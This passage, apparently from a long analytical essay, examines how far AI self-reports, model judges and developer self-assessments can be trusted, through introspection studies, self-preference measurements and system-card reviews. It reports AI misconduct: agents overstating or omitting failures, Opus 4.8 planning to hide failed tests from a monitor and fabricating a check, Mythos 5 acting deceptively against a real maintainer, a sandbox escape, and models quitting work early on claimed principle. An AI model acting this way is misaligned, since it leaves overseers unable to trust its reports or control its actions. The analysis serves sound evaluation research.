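| The same question, in one word and without hedging | Denial | 15 |
| Ignore your guidelines and answer plainly | Affirmation | 19 |
| Write a diary entry as yourself | A human being's day | 24 |

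When the prompt stated that the model had no inner life and then asked about it, the model denied having one 92% of the time. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak reduced this to 49%, about the same as for the base model. The denial seems to depend on the format of an assistant's reply. This is one reason Šekrst gives it no more weight than a trained affirmation.

A model could give the same answer under every wording because its developers had trained it to, so consistency alone would not make its reports informative. The second condition requires researchers to identify a state by some means other than the reports, change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see the report change accordingly. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's injections as an example, though an unreliable one that covers a narrow range of states.

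Šekrst's tracing does not rule out that a report with a known history also depends on an inner state. People learn from others how to say they are in pain, but their reports still depend on the pain. Šekrst concedes this and therefore describes the second condition as unmet for these models, not as refuted.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a good reason for this caution. The researchers tested a newer, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model after each stage of training. It began to distinguish injections from their absence only after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the effect did not depend on any one subject in those pairs. Šekrst stresses that people who compare answers can't see a model's inner states, yet this stage of training left the larger model with reports that partly depend on such states. Šekrst's smaller models might lack that ability, or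 nobody may have looked for it in the right way.

### Training on questions somebody can score

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, agree that a current model's statement that it is in pain is no evidence of pain. But they think training could make such statements informative. They propose roughly the following procedure:

1. Train a model on questions about itself whose answers researchers can find out, such as which subjects it is good at or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer.
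2. Leave whole categories of such questions out of the training, and test the model on them.
3. Remove training text that would teach it stock answers about consciousness, pain or desire.
4. If it does well on the new categories, ask it about those states, and use other methods to look for inner activity that corresponds to its answers.

The third step is problematic because a model trained without text about consciousness may be unable to discuss it. Perez and Long also warn that training a model to introspect could change the states it is supposed to report.

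Perez and Long suggest comparing a model trained on questions about itself with a control model trained on similar questions about the world. The first learns to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT maths questions?" and the control "What is the average accuracy on SAT maths questions?" Suppose that in 30% of later trials the first model says it has desires, and the control says so in 10%. Perez and Long would count the difference as introspective evidence of desires. It would show that training on self-knowledge changed the answers, but the training may only have taught the model to attribute more states to itself.

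Šekrst praises the care of this proposal but demands a stronger test, an experiment that alters the state itself. Perez and Long would take success on unfamiliar categories as some reason to trust a model's answers about pain. They have to assume, like the bank with its 400 uncheckable answers, that the questions whose answers nobody can check are like the ones the model answered correctly.

To test the part of the idea that researchers can score, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict how removing hints from questions affects Qwen's answers. They tested it on new questions, using a measure on which perfect predictions score 100 and always answering "no change" scores about 33. Training raised the copy's score from 44 to 87. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same results, scored 70.5 at predicting Qwen's answers.

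In a second task, the model had to predict the effect of altering its own activations. Given the words "Paris is the capital of", Qwen continues with "France". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed and, if so, what it changed to. The trained copy predicted both correctly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for the trained Llama and 5% for Qwen before training.

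The scores in both tasks come from experiments on the model rather than its own testimony. Scoring is less reliable in a third task, describing what kind of text activates a given inner pattern. The reference answers came from an automated method, and the researchers used another model, which agreed with people 81% of the time, to judge how well each description matched.

Results on the third task also cast doubt on how much advantage a model has in explaining itself. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 at explaining its own patterns, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0 at explaining the same patterns. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, but reached 74.1 after the researchers fitted a conversion between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B. How closely the explainer resembles the model seems to matter more than whether it is the same model. This helps auditors, who could use a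 similar model they have reason to trust.

The copy of Qwen trained to explain the original model differs from it, because the training changed the copy's behaviour. Li and colleagues also trained a separate copy for each kind of question, so they did not test whether learning to answer one kind helps with another. Perez and Long's proposal depends most on this kind of transfer. Li and colleagues advise users to check such explanations by more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

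### Scoring a confession

A developer might also train a model to confess when it has broken the rules. If the training rewards every confession, the model will learn to confess whether or not it broke the rules. If another model scores the confessions by reading the conversation record, it can confirm only the misconduct that appears there.

Suppose a developer gives a model 200 programming tasks in which it could cheat by editing the tests, and a log that the model cannot alter records every edit. The log shows cheating in 50 tasks. The model confesses in 45 of those (90%) and falsely confesses in 3 of the other 150 (2%). These rates don't depend on trusting the model, because the developer checks its confessions against the log.

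But a model rewarded for matching the log may learn to confess only to misconduct that a log would reveal. The developer could test for this by keeping a second log of a different kind of misconduct and never using it in training. If the model confesses to that misconduct too, its honesty extends at least a little beyond what the training rewarded. Nobody can calculate either rate for misconduct that leaves no trace.

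### A second witness

Reading a model's activations might seem to avoid these difficulties. Anthropic's interpretability team increasingly uses such methods, and Lindsey (2026) gives two reasons in *Interpretability team priorities update*: more of a model's thinking may happen outside its written reasoning, and investigations of misconduct often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

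Activations are lists of numbers that need interpreting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates them into ordinary language. The tool has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

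This training doesn't directly reward true texts. Suppose a certain activation means that the conversation is about medicine, and the first copy always translates it as "the user is a nurse". The second copy can learn to reconstruct the activation perfectly from that phrase, but a person who reads it will form a false belief about the user.

Coming from inside the model therefore does not make the translations an independent check, because a copy of the model may well share the model's errors. The tool is better understood as a second source of testimony. Its clear advantage over the model's own reports is that nobody has to ask the model about itself, so a trained denial is less likely to interfere. Tests with known answers are needed to establish how far to trust it.

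Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some such tests. In one, researchers deliberately made a model misbehave, so they knew what was wrong with it, and automated investigators had to find out. Investigators with the translation tool did better than those using other methods. The tool also picked up facts about users, such as their occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation.

Other tools for reading activations have needed correction. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that lists the concepts a model represents at each layer. The original version averaged over many positions in a text, some of which added enough noise to corrupt the result. The new version discards groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. An auditor who treated the first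 version's output as a plain record of the model's thoughts would have mistaken some of the noise for part of that record.

Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations. These tools are hardest to evaluate where they would be most useful. For instance, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, translations of the model's activations indicated that it sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no independent way to know what the model believed, so they looked for support from other methods.

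Researchers can look for such support by counting how often the tool gives the same reading when it should not. Suppose the translations mention a test in 30 of 100 safety tests. If they also do so in 25 of 100 ordinary conversations, the reading barely distinguishes the two settings. If they do so in only one conversation, the reading does distinguish them, though it might be responding to the odd style of test prompts. Researchers could then weaken the pattern that the tool translates as "this is a test" and run the same prompts again. If the model then behaves differently, they have evidence that the pattern affects its behavior, and this evidence doesn't rely on the model's report or the translation being accurate. They would still need to rule out that the pattern stands for something else, such as general suspicion of the user.

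## Experiments on models judging their own work and that of similar models

Developers often use a model as a judge when they have far more answers to grade than people can read. If nothing else determines the grades, the judge's verdicts become the answer key. A developer who then has a model grade its own answers is doing what Roxanne did when she checked her gas gauge against its own readings. This is easy to overlook when the judge runs as a separate program, because its verdicts look like any other test scores.

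The developer can avoid the circularity by giving the judge reference answers from experts, so that it only has to decide whether each answer matches the reference. Where there are no reference answers, people can grade a small sample by hand.

### A reported score of 94%

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. Its judge accepts every right answer, but also 70% of the wrong ones:

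| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8,000 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 1,400 | 600 |

The developer sees only that the judge accepted 9,400 answers, and reports a score of 94%. About 15% of the accepted answers are wrong, but rereading the 600 rejected answers would not reveal this, because the judge was right to reject all of them.

If someone grades 20 randomly chosen answers by hand, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be a wrong answer that the judge accepted. A sample of 100 is enough for a rough correction. It will contain 14 such answers on average, so the developer subtracts 14 points from the judge's 94% and gets 80%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Without the judge, the same 100 hand grades would give a margin of about 8 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add very little precision.

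This correction applies only to this model. Suppose the developer uses the same judge on a rival that is right 85% of the time. The rival makes different mistakes, and the judge accepts only 30% of them. The rival's reported score is 89.5%, so it ranks below the first model, which is less accurate. The judge only has to make the same mistakes as the first model for this to happen, even if it doesn't recognise either model's work.

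### Favouritism, generosity and better work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above other outputs of the same quality. It is hard to measure, as three imaginary judges show. Each scores its own answers and a rival's out of ten, and people score the same answers:

| | Judge's score for its own answers | Human score for them | Judge's score for the rival's answers | Human score for them |
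|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge B | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Judge C | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Judge A rates its own answers higher because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that researchers can mistake this for bias if they don't account for quality, for example with human scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted score from the score a judge gives its own answers. This shows that judge A doesn't overrate its own answers, but it doesn't distinguish judge B, which overrates everyone's answers, from judge C, which favors its own. Telling them apart requires comparing how much each judge overrates its own answers with how much it overrates the rival's.

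Even judge C may favour its own answers only because it shares their mistakes, like the judge that accepted 70% of the wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identify this as a flaw in earlier measurements. A judge that answered a question wrongly may prefer a wrong answer to it, whether or not that answer is its own. They estimate that dealing with this problem could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

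Favouritism and shared mistakes both mislead anyone who relies on the scores, but they need different remedies. Hiding which model wrote each piece of work may reduce favouritism, but it does nothing about mistakes that the judge and the writer share.

### Measurements of self-preference

An early and influential experiment linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B to be better or worse at recognising their own text, and found that self-preference rose with self-recognition. This is better evidence of a causal link than comparing models without this training would provide, though the training may have changed the judges in other ways. A model may also prefer its own text without recognising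 it, because it writes in the style it rates most highly.

Newer models still show the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The researchers measured a model's bias as the difference between the rank it gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. For example, a model that ranks its answer second when the others rank it fourth has a bias of two places.

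All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in the ranking. The comparison concerns a single answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well. Judges also have to rank the answers, so they can't be generous to all of them. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear change as the conversations got longer.

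However, the other seven judges' rankings can be medically wrong. If only one model's answer took account of a new drug warning, and that model ranked its answer first while the others ranked it fifth, the measure would record a bias of four places even though the model's ranking was correct. The measure also can't distinguish favouritism from shared mistakes or a preference for a familiar style.

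Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models choose from ready-made sentences. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify the model behind one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one.

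Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Including those two raised it to 0.18 points, but an analysis that let the bias vary between judges again found no significant effect.

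Labels did affect the scores. Selections averaged about 4.9 when the researchers described them as "your own selection" and about 4.5 when they attributed them to "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own selection" label, and whether the label was true made almost no difference.

The two experiments are compatible if much of the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured came from wording or shared medical mistakes, since the story task involved neither. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, provide some support for this. They had four models write drafts under instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. After the program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it, the model accepted or rejected the edit. The models showed little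 or no tendency to protect their own drafts. Self-preference may be weaker where the right verdict is clear, but four models and one kind of task are not enough to establish that.

Judges also differ in the direction of their bias. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers on one set of chatbot prompts, and found biases ranging from −38% to +90%. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can increase it. Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

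### What a label can't reveal

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested Claude models for self-preference, meaning whether they rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. It published the result in the system card, a developer's report on the tests of a model it releases. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that card, the label made a difference of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

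This is a good test for favouritism that depends on a label. It would not detect a preference for Claude's style or a failure to notice Claude's typical mistakes, because these affect the score with or without the label.

*Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* describes a bias that such a test could miss. Telling models who had done the work hardly changed their ratings, but they were more lenient when they judged work they had just done in the same conversation. One monitor distinguished correct from incorrect code with an AUROC of 0.99 when the code was ready-made, but 0.89 when it had written the code itself. Part of that drop could be due to failure to notice bugs rather than leniency, since the bugs in a model's own code are ones it already missed while writing.

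Stated authorship had a negligible effect here, which seems to conflict with the story experiment. The results may differ because a judge relies more on a label when it has little other evidence, as with a list of story elements that has no correct score.

A clearer test would be to ask a model to compare its own output with better human work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and none met its standard for employees. If one of these models preferred its own output to an employee's better version, quality couldn't explain the preference. But the model might prefer machine-written text in general. To check, one could ask it to compare a rival model's output with the same human work.

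### Models that make the same mistakes

A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge from another company, but this helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Across more than 350 models, agreement reached 60% on some tests.

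Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were more accurate. The link with accuracy is more worrying, because developers tend to choose accurate models as judges. Kim and colleagues mention that it may be partly harmless, since some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and good models may choose those more often. In 2025, Goel and colleagues proposed a related measure that also uses agreement on right answers and the probabilities that models assign. Both groups found that errors are correlated across models from different companies.

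Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of *k* judges is worth roughly this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families, but the average correlation between them was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent ones.

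The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority verdict of 100 people, and the researcher deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

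The panel got 72.0% of the items right and its best member 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. But a developer can't identify the best judge without human labels.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring shared errors can make a small lead look conclusive. Suppose one system leads another by 4 points, and treating ten judges as independent gives a margin of error of 3 points. If that margin comes entirely from the judges' errors, counting them as 3.5 independent judges raises it to about 5 points, and the lead is no longer significant. Hossain and colleagues found that leads lost significance in this way in up to 28% of their comparisons. They recommend using a small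 set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy, identify their shared mistakes and choose a voting method.

Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model. This may be because of shared training, or because all the judges read the instructions literally while the human raters followed unwritten conventions. The data were not enough to tell which.

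### Steps towards independence

Of the checkers these measurements can compare, a second model from the same developer is usually the least independent. A model from another developer is more independent, but how much more depends on the pair. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports correlations between pairs of judges ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula, the least similar pair was worth about 1.7 independent judges and the most similar about 1.2. To measure the correlation for its own pair, a developer needs questions with known answers.

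A tool that runs code is independent in a different way, because it shows what a program does regardless of what any model expected. The model's errors can still enter through the choice of tests, as with the leap-year program whose tests treated 1900 as a leap year. Using tests that someone else wrote keeps the model's errors from entering this way. The instruction checker that Guey and Bougault used is independent in the same way but narrower, since it can determine whether a draft meets the word limit but not whether the draft is good.

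A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. But the model can still prove the wrong statement. A model asked to prove that a billing program never overcharges anyone might write a formal claim that covers only orders with fewer than zero items. There are no such orders, so the claim is true and the checker accepts the proof. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the question, though this often takes much less time than checking the proof. None of the judge studies above measured how often models substitute the wrong statement in this way.

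Studies of model judges usually treat human graders' labels as the truth, and human graders don't share a model's training. But a fluent, wrong answer can mislead both a person and a model judge, and a grader who sees the judge's verdict first may approve it without checking. For a hand-graded sample to be an independent check, the graders should work without seeing the verdicts and look up what they don't know.

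### An agent's text returning through a tool

An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading what they return. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* argues that a tool can return text written by a language model to an agent as evidence. In its main example, an agent calls a tool named "risk_expert", which passes the request to a second language model. That model replies that the task is high risk. The software records the reply as a tool result, just as it would record a temperature reading, and the agent bases its recommendation on it, even though no one has observed anything about the task.

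The paper generalises this into a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", according to which such systems can't eliminate circular justification. It makes three assumptions:

1. The software treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. Statements from language models may affect which statements the system treats as established.

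In the proof, the agent passes a claim to a second model and receives a reply. That reply counts as an observation under the second assumption and can affect the standing of the original claim under the third, so one generated statement has helped to establish another.

The theorem adds almost nothing to the assumptions, and the paper itself describes it as a direct consequence of them. Where the conclusion goes further, the assumptions don't support it, because they allow generated statements to affect a claim's standing but don't require it. For example, an agent whose only tool is a thermometer never sends its claims to a second model. The assumptions show only that the software does nothing to prevent circular justification, which is a fair criticism but a weaker one than saying that circularity is inevitable.

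The proof also relies on the inference that if the reply is the same type of statement as the claim, it comes from the same process. As with a second doctor's opinion, the reply's value as evidence depends on how often the two sources are wrong about the same things, and researchers have to measure that.

The paper's remedy is to sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform observations. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the software should never count as observations or give more than weak support. This would have prevented the mistake with the risk tool, but a tool's class is a poor guide to how much its output should count. The judge in the 94% example is a generator, and its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, because it accepts 100% of right answers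 and 70% of wrong ones. A generator that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has a ratio of 19.

The classes can also fail to catch an agent's own text. Suppose an agent guesses that a supplier's safety certificate is valid and saves this in a company database. When it later queries the database, which is classed as an observer, the query correctly returns the entry, but the entry is only the agent's guess. If another agent has meanwhile copied the entry into a report, the first agent may find two apparently separate confirmations. Both would exist even if the certificate had expired, so neither is further evidence that it is valid. To detect this, the software has to record where each entry came from, and someone has to trace it back to a source other than an agent, such as the body that issued the certificate.

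An agent can misinterpret a genuine observation when it has caused what it observes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The failures were real, so a correct label on the tool would not have helped. Repeating the runs with a higher limit would have shown whether the models or the settings caused the failures.

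## Self-assessment in developers' reports and in deployed agents

GPT-6 Astra distorted a test of other models by setting their output limit too low. At least one developer has let a model work on the software used to test it, so a model could make the same kind of mistake in a test of itself.

### A model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could use such access to influence how its capabilities are measured.

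Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It believed that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. It said the problem could grow because teams with little time may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It was developing mitigations.

A lack of evidence of dangerous goals is a weak reason to think a model is safe if the model helped to debug the tests that looked for them. Suppose a safe model passes those tests 95% of the time. A model with dangerous goals passes 30% of the time if it has no access to the test software, and 90% of the time if it does. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 in favour of safety without the access, but only 1.06 with it. Anyone who cites the pass to show that the access was harmless is assuming that the model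 didn't misuse it.

Anthropic also had evidence from tests of Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, and from employees' reports on using the model. This evidence is independent of the debugging as long as it didn't pass through the same software. The argument from training methods doesn't depend on the tests of Opus 4.6, but it does depend on how well Anthropic had assessed earlier models.

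Neither of Anthropic's reasons covers honest mistakes. Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of the 100 questions on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. While fixing a crash, the model changes the grading program so that it accepts only exact wording, and the score falls to 45. The model now looks safer than it is, although it had no hidden goal. The team could catch this by rerunning an older model with a known score after every software change, and by grading some stored answers by hand.

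The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5. The model's system card offers some support for this. Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the level above which Anthropic could not easily rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research, so the company relied mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. Their opinions didn't depend on the test software, but they weren't independent of one another, because the employees use the same model at the same company.

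Other developers face the same problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up an international agenda for safety research, to which more than 100 people contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight.

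### A safety report reviewed by another Claude model

Three months later, Anthropic had a model check a safety report before publication. The report, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, includes a long assessment of Opus 4.8's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic gave a near-final draft to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that could read many of the company's internal chat channels, including most of the discussion behind the assessment. The company asked it whether the draft misrepresented that discussion or left out important concerns, and requested a short opinion for publication.

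Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and reported no false statements. It also identified three places where the draft could better reflect the internal discussion:

- In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The draft concluded that this had not affected the model's outward behaviour, but no test looked specifically for a model that games its training.
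- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The draft didn't clearly connect users' reports of this with evidence from the model's activations.
- The draft made a claim about the last stage of training, and Mythos Preview recommended confirming that someone had checked it on the released version.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of gaming.

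The criticisms are more useful to an outsider than the praise. A reader can confirm that the card lacks a test of gaming by looking through it, without trusting Mythos Preview. The verdict that the draft contained no false statements rests on private messages, so outsiders have to trust the model about that.

The value of that verdict depends on how often the reviewer would notice a false statement. Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of containing a serious false statement, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. A clean review then lowers that chance to about 5% if the reviewer catches 80% of serious false statements, but only to about 17% if it catches 20%. Anthropic could measure this rate by planting errors in copies of the draft and counting how many the reviewer finds, but it published no such figure with the review.

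The prompt also told Mythos Preview not to read earlier reviews of this kind. When Anthropic omitted this instruction, the model found information about its review of the previous card, for Opus 4.7, and produced a very similar review. Someone who saw both might have thought the model had reached the same verdict twice independently.

Even a perfect reviewer with this task could establish only that the report matched the internal discussion. If the staff had overlooked a flaw in Opus 4.8, no message would mention it. The staff had also relied on Claude models for much of their evidence. Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts. In a further audit of the new model's behaviour, Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 each conducted about half of the roughly 2,600 sessions. Mythos Preview was therefore partly reviewing a report on its own work, and the models involved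 may share errors.

Outside reviewers avoid some of these problems but have less to work with. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysts assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were but did not test the models. Mythos Preview had access to internal discussion, which is the main advantage of its review.

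Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its card for Sonnet 5, and did so again in September 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. These reviews would be more informative as a series if Anthropic recorded which problems in each assessment were discovered later and whether the reviewer had mentioned them.

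### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent's account of its own work is easier to test, because others can often check what it did. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Epoch AI measured the gains itself, so it could tell that both models' write-ups overstated the results.

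A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare this year's sales with last year's, but last year's file is missing. The agent estimates the old figures and delivers a table without saying so. The manager can check the arithmetic, but the table gives no sign that a file was missing.

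Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. How complete a model's reports are therefore depends on the product's instructions, and a rate measured in Codex may not hold in another company's product built on the same model.

Anthropic measured omissions by giving models records of coding sessions that had partly failed, for example because some tests didn't pass or a requested feature was missing. A simulated user then asked for a summary of the work without asking whether anything had gone wrong, and sometimes added that it looked like a great job. Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.

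The card calls this a fivefold drop, but the figures show a drop of more than sevenfold. The error is in the part that Mythos Preview reviewed, which suggests that readers should not take "no false statements" to mean that someone had checked every number. The review was not necessarily careless, because Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview not to look for minor mistakes and may have changed the figures after the draft.

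Suppose that 30 of an agent's 100 coding sessions have gone wrong, and that it never reports a problem in a session that went well. These rates determine how far a user can trust a summary that mentions no problems:

| Share of flawed sessions in which the agent omits the problem | Summaries that mention no problem | Of those, summaries of flawed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | about 78 | 11% |
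| 3.7% | about 71 | 1.6% |

The improvement matters, but users can't count on the same rates in their own work. Anthropic notes that the sessions were shorter than many in which the behaviour occurs in practice, and that the tested model had not produced them. The testers also knew about the problems. An agent can't report a bug it never notices, so its summaries of real work may omit more than this test suggests.

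The same card gives examples from research work in which Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers. It claimed to be monitoring proposed code changes when it was not, and in another case it fabricated a check. These examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a good score for honest summaries did not rule out false reports in real use.

### A stated judgement and the conduct that followed

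The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) shows why asking an agent what it thinks would be wrong can fail to predict its conduct. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took deceptive and hostile action against a real software project and the person who maintained it. The institute reports that no harm resulted. It ran the test with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so the episode is poor evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour.

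The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

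The model correctly judged that the attack would be harmful, but this judgement did not predict what it did. It may not have assessed the harm while working on the task, or it may not have treated the target as real. In either case, asking the model only whether an action is harmful does not establish whether it will take that action.

A tester can measure how well a model's judgments of actions predict its conduct by comparing the two across many scenarios. If the model condemns the actions it later takes as often as those it doesn't take, its condemnation doesn't help predict what it will do.

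### Who keeps the record

Companies that have used an agent for months may prefer to judge it by its record. The value of the record depends on who keeps it. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 refunds for a shop:

| Record | Who keeps it | Failures recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The agent | 0 |
| Complaints | The customers | 6 |
| Payment records | The bank | 15 |

If the shop relies on the summary, it will conclude that the agent has never failed. The complaints don't depend on the agent, but they leave out nine customers who have not noticed that their money is missing. The bank's records are the most complete, though they wouldn't show if the agent had refunded someone who wasn't entitled to it.

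A developer's own monitoring is more independent than an agent's summary but less independent than an outsider's records. The developer runs the monitors, but the monitors read what the agent writes. Anthropic found an example of this weakness during internal use of Opus 4.8. A second language model was checking the last 400 kilobytes of the agent's transcript for failed tests, to keep the agent from finishing too early. Opus 4.8 reasoned that the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its work. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push earlier mentions of failure out of the last 400 kilobytes.

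Opus 4.8's plan would have made the checker's verdict worthless even if Opus 4.8 was right about the tests. The checker would have been harder to mislead if it had read the results from a log that the test program wrote and the agent could not alter.

Outsiders sometimes find problems that the developer's monitoring doesn't cover. While testing Mythos 5.1, a partner organisation saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it in the system card. The discovery didn't depend on Anthropic, but the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. An outside record is more independent if the outsider may publish it without the developer's permission.

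### No failures in *n* trials

Suppose an agent completes *n* tasks, and a trustworthy record shows no failures. This doesn't mean that its failure rate is zero. If it fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we look for the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

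n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n:

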